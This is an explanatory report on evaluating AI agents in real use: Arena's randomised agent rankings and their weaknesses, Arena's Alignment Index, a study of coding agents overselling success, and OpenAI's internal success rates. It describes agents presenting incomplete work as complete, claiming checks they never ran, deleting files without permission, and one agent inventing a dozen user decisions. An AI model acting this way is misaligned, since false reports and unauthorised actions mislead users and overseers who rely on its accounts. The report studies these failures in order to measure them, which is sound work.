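Even a benchmark score that passes all these checks covers only tasks written in advance. In ordinary use, people ask for things no test includes, change their minds after a first draft, correct the agent and sometimes give up. Turning usage logs into fixed tasks loses most of this, because the original user is no longer there to react.

Arena, which ranks chatbots by having people vote between two answers, launched a ranking of agents called Agent Arena in June 2026. Visitors to its website give a job to a single agent, which can run commands, search the web and write files. Arena infers the outcome from what happens in the session, such as whether the user approves the work or complains about it, rather than from votes between two agents.

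### Random assignment

Ordinary usage logs are a poor basis for comparing agents because people choose which agent gets which job. Suppose agent A completes 90% of easy jobs and 60% of hard ones, while agent B completes 80% and 40%. If staff give A 20 easy jobs and 80 hard ones, and give B the reverse, A completes 66 of its 100 jobs and B completes 72, so B looks better on the totals even though A is better at both kinds of job.

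Arena avoids this by choosing the model at random for each session. Over many sessions, every model gets about the same mix of easy and hard jobs and of patient and impatient users, so large differences in outcomes must come from the models.

Arena uses a method it calls causal tracing, which treats an agent as a set of components, including the main model, the tools and the standing instructions. Arena plans to sample each component independently so that it can measure their effects separately. For the first ranking it varied only the main model, so the scores describe models in Arena's own harness. An employer who uses another harness may see a different order.

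### From sessions to a score

Arena compares each model's average outcome with a baseline in which every model has an equal share. If k models take part and Y₁ to Yₖ are their average outcomes on one signal, then the score of model m is:

net improvement = Yₘ − (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₖ)/k

Here is an invented example with three models, where the outcome is whether the user approved the work:

| Model | Sessions | Share approved | Net improvement |
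|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 600 | 80% | +10 points |
| B | 300 | 70% | 0 |
| C | 100 | 60% | −10 points |

The baseline is 70%, the plain average of the three shares. Users approved 75% of all 1,000 sessions, which is higher only because A handled most of them. Arena also gives more weight to recent sessions, since new models and new kinds of request keep arriving.

Readers can't tell from a net improvement of 10 points how often a model succeeds. If the three models had approval rates of 50%, 40% and 30%, their scores would not change. Arena's chatbot ratings have the same weakness, but here the success rates exist and Arena could publish them next to the scores.

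The score also depends on which other models take part. If a fourth model joins with an approval rate of 30%, the baseline falls to 60% and A's score doubles to +20 points, though A hasn't changed. So a developer who follows a model's score over several months can't tell from the score alone whether the model has improved.

### Five signals

The first leaderboard averaged five signals.

| Signal | How Arena reads it |
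|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task |
| Praise against complaint | Whether messages of explicit praise outnumber explicit complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Command recovery | How many further commands the agent needs after one fails through its own fault, with a penalty for giving up |
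| Invented tools | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist |

Two of these signals don't depend on the user's opinion, so they are harder to influence with a friendly message. But they are only loosely related to whether the agent did the job. An agent could enter forty wrong amounts without any command failing. The recovery count also stops at the next command that runs without an error, so an agent could end it by listing a folder's contents.

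Steerability has a subtler problem that random assignment doesn't solve. An agent is corrected only after it makes a mistake, so a better agent is corrected on different and probably harder tasks. Suppose agent A makes mistakes on 10 hard tasks and fixes 4 of them after a correction, a rate of 40%. Agent B makes mistakes on the same 10 tasks and on 30 easier ones. It fixes 4 of the hard tasks and 24 of the easier ones, or 28 out of 40, a rate of 70%. If the average covers only tasks with a correction, as the definition suggests, B scores far higher even though it leaves 12 tasks unfixed and A leaves 6.

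Because the headline score is a plain average, a model that beats the baseline by 10 points on confirmed success and matches it on everything else scores +2 points. A model whose only strength is a 10-point lead on avoiding invented tools gets the same score. Most employers would much prefer the first model, so they should look at the separate leaderboard for each signal.

On 18 November 2026, Arena revised the signals and their definitions and introduced the Agent Arena Index. Scores from the summer and from December may therefore measure different things, even for the same model.

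### A week of requests

In one week shortly before it published the leaderboard, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks. Writing code made up 17.5% of them, research 10.8%, planning and brainstorming 10.6%, work with images or video 10.2%, creating documents 9.1% and fixing code 8.9%. Agents made about two million tool calls, or 16.5 per session, and users downloaded more than 50,000 files. In about a quarter of sessions the agent used no tools, so those sessions resembled ordinary chat and tested little that is specific to agents. In 8% of sessions, the input had reached at least a million tokens by the end, far more than most benchmarks require.

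The records also show that most people began by handing over a whole job rather than asking for advice. After the first response, they took back control far more often than they gave the agent more freedom. A benchmark with one fixed request per task can't capture this pattern. The pattern matters for reliability because an agent that works well alone may handle a change of plan poorly.

Agents usually covered every part of a multi-part request. When they fell short, they typically left one part incomplete. Less often, they presented incomplete work as complete when they could have pointed out the gap, which Arena calls "bluffing".

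By 13 August, the leaderboard covered 49 models and 1,793,983 sessions. The table shows five models that no other model beat on both score and cost (Arena, 2026).

| Model and effort setting | Net improvement | Cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5, high | +12.19% | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | +10.86% | $1.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | +9.78% | $1.11 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | +8.90% | $0.97 |
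| GPT-5.5, high | +7.73% | $0.74 |

Newer models have since overtaken all five. The costs are informative because they cover whole sessions. Some models with low list prices were expensive to use, either because they took more steps or because users needed more messages to get what they wanted. Those extra messages would not show up in a test without a user.

If the sessions were divided equally, each model would have about 36,600, enough to measure a success rate near 50% to within about half a percentage point. The real margins are wider because many sessions lack some of the signals and older sessions are given less weight. Chance still affects these results much less than it affects those of a 100-task benchmark. The more serious doubts are about what the signals measure and whose work they cover.

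### Approval of unchecked work

One advantage of a user's approval over a rubric is that the user knows what she wanted. In ShellBench's restaurant task, agents failed for naming three sources instead of five, though Zainab, the user, might have been happy with three.

Users may approve work that they haven't checked. Imagine that agent A completes 80% of its tasks and reports its failures, while agent B completes only 70% but always reports success. Users check half of the work and accept the agent's report on the rest. They approve 80% of A's tasks. For B, they approve the 70% that succeeded plus half of the 30% that failed, which comes to 85%. The less capable and less honest agent gets the higher score, and recording more sessions would make that score more precise without correcting the error.

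Random assignment ensures that the agents get similar jobs and users, but it can't correct for users misjudging the results. The size of this error depends on the kind of work. People notice quickly if a website doesn't load, but may never notice a wrong figure in a long report. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often claim to have read files they never opened, so some approvals are probably mistaken.

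Arena's users may also differ from an employer's staff. They chose to bring work to a public website, where many companies wouldn't allow their ledgers or customer records. Arena does not list bookkeeping among its largest categories. Random assignment makes the comparison between models fair for Arena's users, but it can't correct for any differences between their requests and those of an office.

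The mix of tasks changes too. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), users have been able to connect code repositories since August, and Gmail, calendars and other services since October. These connections bring the sessions closer to office work, but an agent's mistake can now also reach people outside the conversation, for example through an email.

### Failures that users miss

In October 2026, Arena published a separate measure of such behaviour, the Alignment Index, based on 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models. It covers unauthorised actions, false attribution (wrongly attributing something to a person or source) and deceptive completion. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. But Arena found that leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they never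 performed.

These failures are well suited to this kind of measurement because a grader can look for them in the trajectory, regardless of what the user thought. The number of sessions also helps, since an equal split would give each model about 3,300. If a model deleted files without permission in 1% of its sessions, Arena would expect to see about 33 cases and could estimate the rate to within about a third of a percentage point. But a large sample doesn't help with failures that leave no trace in the record, such as when an agent misreads a receipt and enters the wrong amount with no sign of doubt.

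Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined overselling of success in 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from Transluce's own work. A model judge collected what the agent told the user and compared each claim with the commands, outputs and errors recorded in the session. A claim counted as overselling if the evidence contradicted it or if the agent reported a check it had never made. It didn't count if the agent had named the specific gap. An oversold claim still counted if the agent later apologised, because the user might already have acted on it.

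The judge called a case severe if the overselling was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a product's design and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented an answer each time and saved a dozen decisions the user had never made. The user noticed the invented decisions only because he couldn't remember being asked about them.

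In a milder example, the agent added a link to a website's menu and listed it as "verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The agent had written the link and the update had gone through, so it was reasonable to believe the link worked, but the agent was wrong to call it verified.

Zhang found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. If a developer's sessions resembled these and were independent of one another, the chance of at least one severe case in 100 sessions would be 1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 84%.

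The true rate of severe cases could well be higher than 1.8%. Whenever the judge, Claude Opus 5, flagged a severe case, GPT-5.6 Sol argued against the verdict and could overturn it. This step removes false alarms but can't add cases that the judge missed, and omissions are hard to spot because the judge has to check the whole transcript. The definition of "severe" also excludes honest mistakes, such as misreading a test log, which can mislead a user just as badly. This helps explain why the 1.8% rate is so far below the 37.24% of reports in which Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim.

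The study can't show which model oversells most. Each model worked on different sessions, which weren't assigned at random, so a model with a high rate may have had harder jobs.

### OpenAI's own researchers

Arena doesn't employ its users, so it can't easily find out whether their work eventually succeeded, but a company can examine its own staff's projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers agents that the company's researchers use every day.

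EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. An overall success rate would be a poor guide to either kind of task, even though both are technical work at the same company.

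No person graded these tasks one by one. In an earlier report from September with the same main title, OpenAI explained that an agent classified the sessions and looked for evidence of how each task had turned out. Task difficulty was the estimated time a human would need. OpenAI excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome, and left out any point on its chart of success over time that had fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for the November comparison.

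Leaving out uncertain cases can shift the reported success rate considerably. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Tasks with a clear outcome may also be easier, since they tend to have tests or a visible result.

It also matters whether anyone helped the agent. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. A researcher may step in just because he has thought of a better idea, not because the agent is failing. But an employer who wants an agent to work alone should use the success rate without intervention.

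OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, the two rates above would average 52%. With four monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, the average would be 68%, even if the agents hadn't changed. Some of the rise since March could therefore come from staff learning which jobs to hand over, which benefits the company but isn't evidence of a more capable model.

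These rates are much lower than METR's measurements suggest. If a curve of the kind METR uses is drawn through success rates of 46% on tasks of about three hours and 35% on tasks of about six hours, it gives a 50% time horizon of just over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about a work week. Naam calculates that 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records for matching models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

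Naam concludes that the benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real work. The gap is too large to dismiss, but part of it comes from differences in what the figures count. Real requests can be vague or impossible, and if more than a fifth were impossible, no agent could reach an 80% success rate at any task length. OpenAI's figures also cover whichever models its staff used, while METR tests one model at a time. Still, METR itself suspects that its horizons are too long. For an employer whose requests are as messy as OpenAI's, the lower figures are probably the better guide.

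The records contain less information about the quality of successful work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff criticised agents' research judgement in interviews and complained of "AI slop". Yet in a survey of 101 people, the typical respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. People at an AI company may be unusually enthusiastic, but the answer is plausible because an expert who can quickly recognise a bad result and start several agents at once can benefit from agents that fail half the time.

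OpenAI was assessing its own products, which gives it a reason to define success generously, although it did publish the unflattering 25%. Figures from different companies are hard to compare. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, but it counted a task if Claude completed most of it under supervision, and Claude produced some of the ratings.

### Keeping a record at the office

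The office manager could collect better evidence about her own work than any of these studies provides. If she is choosing between two agents, she can toss a coin to decide which one handles each new folder of receipts, so that neither gets the easier ones. For each folder, she would record whether she approved the result, what she had to correct and how long the corrections took.

She should also have someone check a random sample of the folders she approved. Suppose she approves 95 of 100 after a quick look, and a bookkeeper who checks 20 of those 95 in full finds errors in two. She can then estimate that about 90% of the approved folders are correct. If the five she rejected were all wrong, the agent's success rate is 0.95 × 90%, or about 86%. With only 20 checks, the true figure could be from about 65% to 94%, so she would need to repeat the check for several months.

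Some errors appear later, when the bank statement arrives or a traveller asks why his refund is short. Arena's sessions have usually ended by then, but the manager can go back to her record, mark the folder as a failure and see whether she approved it.
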